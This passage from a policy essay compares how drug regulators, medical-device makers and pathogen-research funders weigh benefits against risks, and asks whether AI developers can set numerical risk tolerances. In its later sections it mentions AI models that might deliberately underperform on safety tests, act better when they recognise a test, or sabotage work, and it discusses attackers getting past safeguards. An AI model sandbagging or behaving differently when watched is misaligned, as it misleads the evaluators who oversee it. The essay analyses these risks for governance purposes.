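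| Effect | Placebo | High dose | EMA's comment on the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decline in memory and daily functioning (18-point scale) | 1.64 | 1.46 | Significant only in trial 302 |
| Decline on a separate scale of cognition | 5.15 | 4.17 | Only nominally significant, in trial 302 |
| Brain swelling on scans | 2.7% | 35% | Long-term consequences unclear; frequent scanning may not be feasible in practice |
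| Small bleeds in the brain | 6.5% | 19.1% | Same |

A reader can see within a minute that the benefit is less than a fifth of a point on the main scale and the harm is brain swelling in about a third of patients. The table doesn't include a way to weigh points against swelling, so someone still has to judge whether the benefit is worth the harm.

EMA did have one fixed reference point for that judgement, a difference of 0.5 points on the main scale. Biogen had assumed that difference when it planned the trials, and published research also treated it as the smallest that matters to patients. Even the successful trial found a difference of only 0.39. In December 2021 EMA's committee recommended refusal by consensus, on the grounds that Biogen had not shown the drug to work, that the effect would be too small to matter even if it were real, and that the drug's safety was also in doubt. The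 0.5-point mark is a good example of an auditable criterion for benefit because it was written down before anyone knew the results and the drug could fail to meet it.

### A vote on one question, an approval on another

In November 2020, the FDA asked a standing committee of outside experts whether trial 302 could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab works, given everything known about trial 301. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

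FDA approved the drug seven months later by a different route, its accelerated approval pathway for serious diseases. This pathway lets a company show an effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate here was the clearing of plaques, which all the trials had shown convincingly. Dunn (2021), who headed FDA's neuroscience office, wrote to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* and acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed this pathway. The experts had voted on whether the drug helped patients, but nobody had asked them to vote on the question the approval depended on, whether clearing plaques was likely to help.

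FDA gave substantive reasons for relying on the surrogate. Across the trials, groups of patients who lost more plaque tended to decline less, except in the high-dose group of trial 301. FDA's pharmacologists found a similar pattern in six other antibody programmes. FDA also gave weight to patients and carers who had told it they would accept uncertainty for a drug that was likely to work.

FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, recommended against approval. He argued that after-the-fact explanations for trial 301 could not count as much as its planned analysis, which was negative, and that plaque loss in individual patients did not correlate convincingly with how they fared. FDA's pharmacologists, who favoured approval, considered comparisons between individuals unreliable because the trials had randomised patients into groups. FDA summarised Massie's dissent in the same memorandum that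 explained why it was overruling him.

### How outsiders used the record

Because so much of this was public, critics could argue about specifics. Three committee members resigned in protest. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease*, the biostatistician Emerson (2022) contrasted the approval with the terminated trials, the statisticians' objection and the committee's vote. Anyone can also compare FDA's reasoning with EMA's and see where they disagree. Both agencies agreed that trial 301 was negative and that the drug cleared plaques, but FDA accepted plaque clearance as a stand-in for benefit, while EMA's outside experts unanimously rejected it.

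The published evidence also affected insurance coverage. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer that would have paid for most patients, decided to cover the drug only for people in randomised trials, in effect making its own separate assessment of the benefits.

The FDA's decision to rely on plaque reduction looks somewhat better now than it did in 2021. In 2023 the agency gave full approval to lecanemab, another antibody that clears plaques, after a large trial found that it slowed decline by 27%. That result supports the theory that clearing plaques slows decline, but it can't show that aducanumab works.

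### What went wrong anyway

The review of Aduhelm was disorderly despite openness about the evidence. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA staff and Biogen in one year. The true total is unknown because FDA had no "clear record" of informal contacts. FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the outside committee, and FDA staff once asked Biogen to move into its own section a paragraph that FDA had drafted.

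Some of this was already public six months before the approval, when the advocacy group Public Citizen (2020) complained about the collaboration, partly on the basis of Biogen's own press releases. FDA then opened an internal review, which found that the contacts were appropriate overall but that the joint document was a mistake because FDA's own offices disagreed so much. The review is dated 30 May 2021, eight days before FDA approved the drug.

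The change of pathway is more troubling for anyone who wants benefit weighing to be checkable. FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months. On 7 April 2021 an internal expert council gave unfavourable feedback on that option, and three weeks later FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. Between those dates seven senior officials met, and most supported approval, according to documents that Advisory Board (2021) described. Both pathways have written criteria, and FDA could legally use accelerated approval. But it chose between the pathways after it knew which one the drug could pass, so fixing the criteria in advance gave less protection than it appears to.

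FDA also approved the drug for "people with Alzheimer's disease", although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. Biogen had private doubts about such a broad label but planned not to resist it. After public criticism and confusion among doctors, the company asked FDA to clarify which patients should get the drug.

Aducanumab seems to have been unusual. The health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, including aducanumab's (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* reports that FDA approved all three drugs over the objections of its own reviewers or outside advisers. The inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic failure. FDA agreed to keep better records of its contacts with companies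 but refused to set criteria that would send more cases to its accelerated approval council (BioCentury, *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals*, 2025).

After accelerated approval, a company must run a trial to confirm that the drug benefits patients. Biogen never completed this trial for aducanumab. In 2024 it took the drug off the market for financial reasons and wound down its trials, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020), so we will not find out whether FDA's prediction was right. Congress had already tightened the pathway in 2022 by letting FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before receiving accelerated approval.

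### Medical devices: benefits as a last resort

Medical device makers weigh benefits against risks themselves, so their position is closer to an AI developer's. The main idea of their international standard, ISO 14971, is to control when a company may bring up benefits.

Suppose a company designing an infusion pump decides in advance to accept at most one serious overdose per million uses, but estimates that the finished pump will cause three. It must first look for more safeguards, starting with a safer design and ending with warnings to users. If further reduction isn't practicable, it may analyse whether the pump's benefits outweigh the risk. If they don't, the company has to change the pump, restrict its use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for example) or abandon it. The numbers are invented, but the order of steps comes from *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*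 by van Vroonhoven, who convened the group that wrote the standard.

Benefits also matter at a later step, when the company has to evaluate all the remaining risks together because many small risks can add up to a large one. Under the 2007 edition, the company could consider benefits if the total risk failed its criteria. The 2019 edition replaced that two-step approach with a single evaluation of the total risk in relation to the device's benefits. The company has to write down the method and criteria for this evaluation in its plan before it has the results.

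The standard also limits benefits to improvements in someone's health, in the management of patients or in public health, which excludes the maker's revenue and the country's technological leadership. Under draft guidance quoted in Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, the analysis should rest on objective evidence and not on "purely theoretical" risks and benefits.

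The company records all of this in a file, where a reviewer can trace each hazard to its safeguards and to the judgement about the remaining risk. The company keeps updating the file after the device goes on sale. It must actively collect information from users and other sources, and reconsider that judgement if the benefit turns out smaller than expected or a safer alternative appears.

The weak point is that the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must consider regulations, technical standards and the state of the art, but ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit. A lax company could set a generous limit and never have to show that a particular risk is justified by its benefits. Even so, the sequence is stricter than Google's clause on open release, under which a judgement that benefits outweigh risks can replace adequate security, and nobody has to show that better protection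 was impracticable.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists make viruses more transmissible or more harmful to learn how a pandemic might start. They hope the work will lead to better surveillance, vaccines and drugs, but an accident or theft could cause the kind of pandemic it was meant to prevent.

Two estimates of that danger differ by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does this kind of research, replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years.

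The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a formal analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) covers influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and is about 1,000 pages long.

Gryphon quantified risks far more than benefits. It modeled laboratory accidents from the initial error through a worker's infection to a wider outbreak. But it found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections, so it mainly reported relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than a natural strain handled in the same way. Its analysis of theft and deliberate misuse was only partly quantitative. It assessed benefits qualitatively, describing what each type of experiment could contribute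 to public health and whether safer methods could supply the same knowledge.

This helped sort experiments by showing which ones added a lot of risk and which had good substitutes, but it could not settle whether a given experiment was worth doing. If a reader learns only that a modified virus is ten times as dangerous as the natural one and that studying it might improve vaccine planning, they can't tell whether the benefit outweighs the risk, because neither is given as an absolute amount.

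Under a framework adopted in December 2017, the US health department could fund some pathogen research only if reviewers concluded that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no equally effective and safer method existed. The second condition resembles the one on further safeguards in ISO 14971. But the department left almost no public record of these judgments. It didn't publish its reviews or name the reviewers, and the public learned of the first approvals in 2019 from the journal *Science*.

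A broader policy followed in May 2024. It required research institutions to write an assessment of the risks and benefits of the most dangerous category of work, and the funding agency to review it. The policy took effect in May 2025, and in the same week President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it.

US policy in late 2026 stems from that order, which paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place and called for independent oversight, audits and more public transparency. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed without one. The 2024 policy is therefore best read as the government's most detailed attempt at a benefit test, not as a guide to what a laboratory may do today.

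### Why the weighing is easier for drugs

The FDA and EMA could argue about 0.39 points because a controlled trial had produced that number. Placebo groups are useful partly because they stop a company from crediting its drug with improvements that would have happened anyway. Virologists have no such comparison, so if an experiment contributes to a better vaccine ten years later, nobody can check what would have happened without it.

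With most drugs, the people who take the risk also hope to benefit, and they can refuse. The FDA can ask them what risks they would accept, as it did with Alzheimer's patients, and can limit approval to those who stand to gain most. A laboratory outbreak could kill people on other continents who have never heard of the research. Researchers cannot get their consent, and a benefit to "society" may go mostly to countries that can afford the resulting vaccines.

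FDA also doesn't sell drugs, whereas the US health department funds much of the pathogen research that it reviewed under the 2017 framework. Aducanumab shows that a formally independent regulator can become less independent in practice when it works closely with a company for a year. But even then, the statisticians inside FDA, the outside committee, Medicare and European regulators all had the standing and the data to disagree, while pathogen research has had few comparable second opinions.

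Drug regulators can also correct some of their mistakes, because doctors report side effects, companies run follow-up trials, and a disappointing drug can leave the market, as aducanumab did. A laboratory's reviewers, however, can learn little from several years without an accident about a risk that might be one in a thousand per year, and they can't withdraw an escaped virus.

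## Can AI developers state a numerical risk tolerance?

An AI developer could state a numerical risk tolerance in one sentence, such as "We accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that our models help someone start an epidemic." It is harder to show that a particular model stays under the limit. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of data on component failures, and drug regulators can draw on controlled trials. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes, so their estimates depend on long chains of expert judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

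A numerical risk tolerance is still worth stating, because every decision to release a risky model already implies one. But with today's evidence, it is more useful for exposing the assumptions behind a decision than for determining whether a model is within the tolerance.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that developers state directly how much risk is too much. One of its examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. A company can test for an ability, but the test doesn't show why that ability is too dangerous while a slightly weaker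 one is acceptable.

Koessler and her co-authors recommended that a company choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds for release decisions. They considered risk estimates too unreliable to be the main basis for those decisions, but thought risk thresholds could play a more direct part if the estimates improved. They also thought that regulators had more legitimacy than companies to set the risk threshold.

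Even this cautious version would fill a gap. Google's biological threshold, for instance, refers to added harm "at severe scale". If Google also published the level of risk it was trying to stay under, a critic could argue that the threshold is too high to keep risk below that level, or that the level is too lax. At present, critics can't tell which of the two they disagree with.

### From a tolerance to a test

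In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out how to get from a risk tolerance to a test. Most of them work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They would ideally express a tolerance as probability times severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The number makes it easy to see how permissive that limit would be, since a 10% risk every year adds up to about 65% over a decade.

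The company then needs key risk indicators, which are proxies for the danger (such as a score on hacking tasks), and key control indicators, which are proxies for the strength of the safeguards (such as the share of attackers they stop). The indicators have paired thresholds, so if a model reaches a certain risk score, its safeguards must reach a certain control score.

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to shut down a regional power grid. With invented figures, the steps would look like this:

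1. Analysts describe how the attack would happen and estimate that 20 criminal groups a year would try it with the model's help.
2. Experts pick a set of hacking tasks and judge that a model able to complete them would give each unhindered group a 2% chance of success. Completing the set becomes the threshold on the risk indicator.
3. Without safeguards, the developer should expect 0.4 successful attacks a year (20 × 0.02), which is 40 times the limit of 0.01.
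4. The safeguards may therefore let through at most one group in 40. Stopping 97.5% of groups becomes the threshold on the control indicator.
5. The developer tests the finished model. If it completes the tasks and the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third. A stronger model that gave each group a 10% chance of success would need safeguards that stop 99.5% of groups. If the best available safeguards stop only 95%, the developer can stay within its tolerance only with a weaker model, one that gives each group no more than a 1% chance. Campos and colleagues expect that available safeguards will often limit capability in this way, because few exist for the most serious risks.

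A developer can complete the first four steps before it has trained the final model. Campos and colleagues recommend this mainly to avoid delays, but it also makes the decision easier to audit, because the developer can't quietly adjust the thresholds to fit the result.

Developers need to choose the indicators carefully, though, because stopping 97.5% of groups is much harder than refusing 97.5% of requests. If a filter catches 97.5% of attempts, a group that makes 30 independent attempts has about a 53% chance of getting through at least once. In this case, a developer that confused the two measures would underestimate its risk about twentyfold.

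### Where the probabilities come from

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers published a way to estimate figures like the "20 groups" and "2%" above. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps. Analysts describe a scenario, break it into quantities they can estimate, and estimate each one for a world without AI help. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, work out how each quantity would change for a model with a given score, and combine the results into an estimate of overall risk.

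A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model follows an attack through stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Its main quantities are the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage they do. Human experts supplied estimates through a Delphi study, in which participants answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The researchers also had language models act as experts. Both sets of estimates relate the quantities to scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

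A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Many times over, a computer picks a value for each quantity within the experts' range of uncertainty and calculates the resulting damage, which gives a spread of possible losses. The researchers found that AI raised the risk across their models. Depending on the attack, it made attackers more effective, faster or able to reach more targets.

The method is more convincing than the results. Language models that play the role of experts have learned from much the same material, so agreement among them is weak evidence. A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, even though the danger may keep growing. But someone who disputes the total can at least identify which quantity they disagree with.

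*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), applies similar reasoning to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely now, and proposes capability thresholds that would indicate AI was eroding them. In its worked model, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

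Under this model, a developer that tolerated an increase of 0.1 percentage points would have to prevent almost nine-tenths of the added risk. But the model covers only one route to a biological disaster. GovAI notes that anthrax attacks and misuse by states need separate analysis, so a limit on total biological risk would have to account for those risks too.

### Anthropic's numbers for new weapons

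Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports assess the catastrophic risks from all its models. The February *Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that a group with moderate resources might develop a new chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Such a catastrophe would require a serious attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its deliberate or accidental release. Anthropic called each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely", without giving numbers.

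In August it added numerical ranges for each of the three stages and for the total, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The fourth row below is the product of the three stage ranges.

| Stage | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given group makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The weapon is then used or escapes within a decade | 5% | 20% |
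| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Total per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The low and high ends of the total range are each ten times the corresponding figure for one group, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten groups. Each stage spans at most a factor of ten, but multiplying the stages produces a 400-fold range.

Mowshowitz's account leaves it unclear whether the August range describes the total risk or only the part that AI adds. It probably describes the total, because in February Anthropic discussed the catastrophe's likelihood as part of the general threat and assessed its own models separately. If so, a company that set a tolerance for marginal risk would also need to estimate how much its model adds.

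A fixed tolerance of 1 in 500 per decade is a useful example because it falls inside Anthropic's range. It is roughly Britain's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site, and would be far too lenient for a weapon worse than COVID-19. The risk is a fortieth of this tolerance at the low end of the range and ten times the tolerance at the high end, so the developer can't say whether it complies until it decides which part of the range counts.

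A simulation like SaferAI's can narrow the range. If there are ten groups, the stages vary independently, and each probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale (so 1–2% is as likely as 5–10%), the middle 90% of results runs from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 180, a 30-fold range. Whether the risk is acceptable still depends on the rule.

| Figure that the rule uses | Risk per decade | Within 1 in 500? |
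| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Average | About 1 in 600 | Yes, narrowly |
| Level with a 5% chance of being too low | About 1 in 180 | No |
| Worst case | 1 in 50 | No |

The result also depends on assuming that the stages are independent. A more capable AI might both encourage more groups to try and help them succeed, so the values for the stages would rise together. If they were perfectly correlated, the average would be about 1 in 300, which is over the limit. A usable tolerance therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a number, and the developer should set both before seeing the estimate.

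A wide range can still be enough to reach a decision. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per decade, Anthropic's whole range would exceed it, so nobody would need to narrow the estimate.

The range matters for benefit weighing too. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. If we take $100 billion as a low reading and assume that the new weapon would do ten times as much damage as COVID-19, Anthropic's range corresponds to expected damages of between $500 million and $200 billion a year. In February Anthropic worried that blocking every relevant use of its models could seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. If blocking removed the whole risk but cost society $10 billion a year in lost research, it would be worthwhile at the top of the range but not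 at the bottom.

Mowshowitz thinks several inputs are too low. He expects large states to be much more likely to attempt such a project if they think it can succeed, and he thinks the estimate for use or escape is far too low given the historical record. If the top of the range for attempts were 50% instead of 10%, the high end of the total would be 1 in 10 per decade. Critics could not have objected so specifically to the word "plausible" in February.

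### Test scores are not risk tolerances

Some developers publish numbers that look like risk tolerances but measure how a model performs on tests. xAI's framework of August 2025 required a model to keep its dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty test, and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders can check such criteria, but nobody knows how a dishonesty rate on a test translates into a chance of catastrophe. If a new model cut the rate from 49% to 20%, xAI couldn't say whether the risk of losing control of it had halved or barely changed.

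Campos and colleagues would call these thresholds on indicators. The risk tolerance that the thresholds are supposed to implement is missing, and so is the risk model that would connect the two.

Anthropic's February tests for new biological weapons show why the connection matters. In one trial of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, PhD-level experts tried to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 Anthropic required to rule out the dangerous level of ability. But the model crossed the lower alert threshold on all six computational biology tasks and the upper one on three. It also scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology on which human PhDs scored 0.14, though Anthropic considered that test a weak signal with no clear link to a threshold.

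Anthropic concluded from this mixture that the risk was low, with substantial uncertainty. That may well have been right, since experts who probed the model for two days found its strategic judgement poor. But the thresholds didn't determine the conclusion, so someone at Anthropic had to decide how much each test should count. A risk model would have recorded that decision.

A developer can put a number on a risk without stating how much risk it will tolerate. Anthropic prioritized the risk of sabotage by AI models partly because such sabotage might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This is a relative increase, so comparing it with an absolute limit requires knowing the starting probability.

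### Estimating without a failure record

The most obvious objection to numerical tolerances is that nobody can check them against experience. The fact that a catastrophe has never happened is weak evidence about the size of a rare risk. A developer would need about 3,000 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk was below 1 in 1,000. At the same confidence level, three years without one are compatible with an annual risk of more than 60%.

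Risk modellers estimate the steps of a scenario separately, because evidence is available for some of them. Criminals attack companies every day, so analysts can count attempts and losses. Trials can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and hired attackers can test safeguards. Analysts can only guess at other steps, such as how many groups want to build a new kind of weapon.

Even the measurable steps can rest on little evidence. MCNAIR examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the scarce expertise needed for new weapons. Most of the case depended on experts' experience working with the model. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Three people can spot an alarming ability, but they can't tell from their impressions whether the chance of success is 1% or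 5%.

A developer can allow for weak evidence with a safety margin, for instance by applying its limit to the high end of the estimate. This protects the public, but it might keep a useful model off the market. If the true risk were near the low end of Anthropic's range, using the high end would overstate it by a factor of about 400. The developer would at least have a reason to gather better evidence, since narrowing the range would be the way to get the model released.

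### Dangers that nobody listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios that the people who built it thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this a central complaint about AI developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay in a series that represents the authors' own views.

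Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or provided for estimating probabilities. The frameworks also concentrated on dangers the companies already understood. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues considered this backwards, because a company could reasonably exclude a danger it had shown to be improbable, but poor understanding is a reason to plan for greater risk.

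Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment later turned out to have a gap. The company's models have filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters failed to run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the traffic carried an "internal use" flag and came from roughly 50,000 people. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised the assessment's rating from "very low" to "low".

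In the power grid example, a gap like this would make the calculated risk too low without changing any test score. Suppose the safeguards stop 97.5% of the groups that face them, but one group in 20 finds a way around them. The safeguards would stop about 92.6% of groups overall, and the annual risk would rise from 1% to about 3%.

A developer can set aside part of its risk tolerance for dangers it hasn't listed. If it accepted a total risk of 1 in 1,000, it might allow the scenarios it has modelled to use only half of that. Nobody can directly verify that the reserve is the right size, but it shouldn't be arbitrary. Each incident that earlier assessments missed is a reason to enlarge the reserve, and the developer could publish the size of each increase.

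Collman and colleagues would probably consider a modest reserve far too small. They believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding. They also point out that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, so the evidence could become less reliable just as the model became more dangerous. A small safety margin doesn't help much against that, because all the tests could be wrong in the same direction.

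### Would words be more honest?

People who distrust these estimates may prefer a description such as "low risk, with substantial uncertainty", which doesn't imply that anyone can distinguish a 1 in 700 chance from a 1 in 900 chance. A precise number can also lead people to trust a guess more than they should, especially when the same company chooses the limit, builds the model and selects the experts.

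But words hide the same judgement. Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but their overall ratings are verbal. In August the company wrote out what amounts to a formula for the harm from misaligned models:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic applied this to misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that would be widespread, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. It described the terms in phrases instead of numbers. For example, it judged severe, widespread and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and thought it "somewhat likely" that someone would prevent the resulting harm. Two readers could agree with every sentence even if one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 50 and the other takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, a 200-fold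 difference that a numerical range would have revealed.

The ratings have the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers learn that Anthropic thinks the risk rose, but not by how much, and Mowshowitz doubts that the ratings have strict definitions. Outside reviewers can still judge whether the evidence supports a rating, even though they have no defined probability to test. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

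Collman and colleagues want companies to quantify their uncertainty, even if the first number is a guess, and then to update it. They suspect that developers avoid this because an honest total would look unacceptable and frighten investors and policymakers. Legal caution could explain it just as well, since a published admission that a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death would greatly help anyone suing it. In either case, the company has an incentive to stay vague, so voluntary tolerances may remain rare even if the science improves.

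A range is the sensible compromise between a single number and a verbal description. "Between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade" avoids false precision and is far more informative than "highly unlikely". A range also leaves the company more open to criticism if its estimate is bad, which benefits everyone else.

### What AI can borrow from older industries

Most of the machinery for numerical tolerances already exists elsewhere. The conditions that make it work are often missing in AI.

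| Borrowed practice | Familiar from | What AI lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A maximum frequency for a given harm | Aviation, chemical plants | A regulator that sets the limit |
| Chains of events with a probability for each step | Nuclear power | Failure rates from long service |
| Tests of parts to predict how a whole system behaves | Aviation | Systems that behave the same way in tests and in use |
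| Correction after accidents and near misses | Aviation, medicine | Frequent, comparable events and full reporting |

The third row is the hardest to fix. Unlike a pump, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Attackers also adapt. Once one person finds a way past a safeguard and shares it, many others can use it, so treating their attempts as independent can badly understate the risk.

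Companies would also have to divide the limit among themselves. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, and they would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process. Suppose the public accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a particular catastrophe from the whole industry. If ten developers posed similar risks, each could account for about 1 in 10,000. If each instead set its own limit at 1 in 1,000 and used all of it, the total would be about ten times what the public had accepted. Aviation regulators could divide up a permitted accident rate, but nobody has the authority to do the same for AI companies worldwide.

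Cyberattacks are the best place for a developer to start setting a numerical risk tolerance. They happen often enough for analysts to compare predictions with events, and much of the damage can be measured in dollars. If a company predicted that a model would add between $50 million and $500 million a year to losses from fraud and ransomware, investigators could later look for signs that the prediction was badly wrong, although separating the model's effect from other causes would be difficult. No comparable check exists for a biological weapon worse than COVID-19. A developer can still publish its range, its limit and its rule for handling uncertainty, but outsiders will have to judge its assumptions without outcomes to compare them with.

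## Can the benefits of an AI model be measured against its risks?

Developers can measure some benefits of an AI model, but rarely in the same unit as its risks. The measured benefit also depends heavily on what they assume would happen if they withheld the model. For example, using the model to find and fix a flaw in a web browser adds little benefit if another company's model would have found the flaw a month later.

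Developers cite four main kinds of benefit: value to a model's users, help in defending against attacks, scientific progress, and the influence a developer gains by staying at the frontier.

### Value to users

The price customers pay for a model is a rough minimum for its value to them, because people rarely buy something they think is worth less than its price. Economists can estimate the value of a free service by offering people money to give it up for a month and seeing how much they demand. A developer could run this experiment on its old and new models, and the difference between the two amounts would estimate the value the new one adds. Because this estimate would be in dollars, the developer could compare it with expected losses from fraud or cyberattacks, though people would be less comfortable comparing it with expected deaths.

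Time saved is another measure of benefit. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average. At $50 an hour and 45 working weeks a year, that would be worth about $16,000 a year per scientist. But people can misjudge how much time they save, and the figure covers all the AI they use. Only the extra time a new model saves would count in favour of releasing it, which would be about 40 minutes a week if the model were 10% more helpful than the tools scientists already had.

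### Project Glasswing and the value of defence

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had similar models. In June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations.

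According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reported that Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks. The two efforts may have differed in scale, but a comparison with the previous model is the right kind of evidence for a release decision.

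Outsiders can't check most of what the partners found, because companies often fix their own software quietly. They can follow only the open-source part, as the German trade site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May totals to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the totals.

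| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but fixes still cover less than 2% of the possible flaws. Although fixes lag behind confirmed flaws, Anthropic considers them a more reliable sign of impact. It notes, however, that users may not have installed them. The bottleneck is the human work of confirming each flaw, reporting it and writing a fix, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

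The security company VulnCheck gave a much harsher verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 1,654 duplicates and only 217 fixes. KIberblick traced the 217 to a narrower category in Anthropic's records. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

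Some of the criticism is still valid. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports that Anthropic had sent him. Nineteen described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. A fair account would subtract his wasted hours from the programme's benefits.

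Even a confirmed fix is only a stand-in for the benefit, which is the damage it prevents:

value of a fix = chance that attackers would otherwise have used the flaw before someone else fixed it × damage they would have done

Suppose attackers would have used 1% of the 629 fixed flaws, at an average cost of $10 million each. The fixes would then be worth about $63 million. If other defenders would have fixed half of those flaws in time, the value would drop to about $31 million. These assumptions are invented, but accounting for other defenders' fixes matters in practice. VulnCheck described a case in which another company, AISLE, found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

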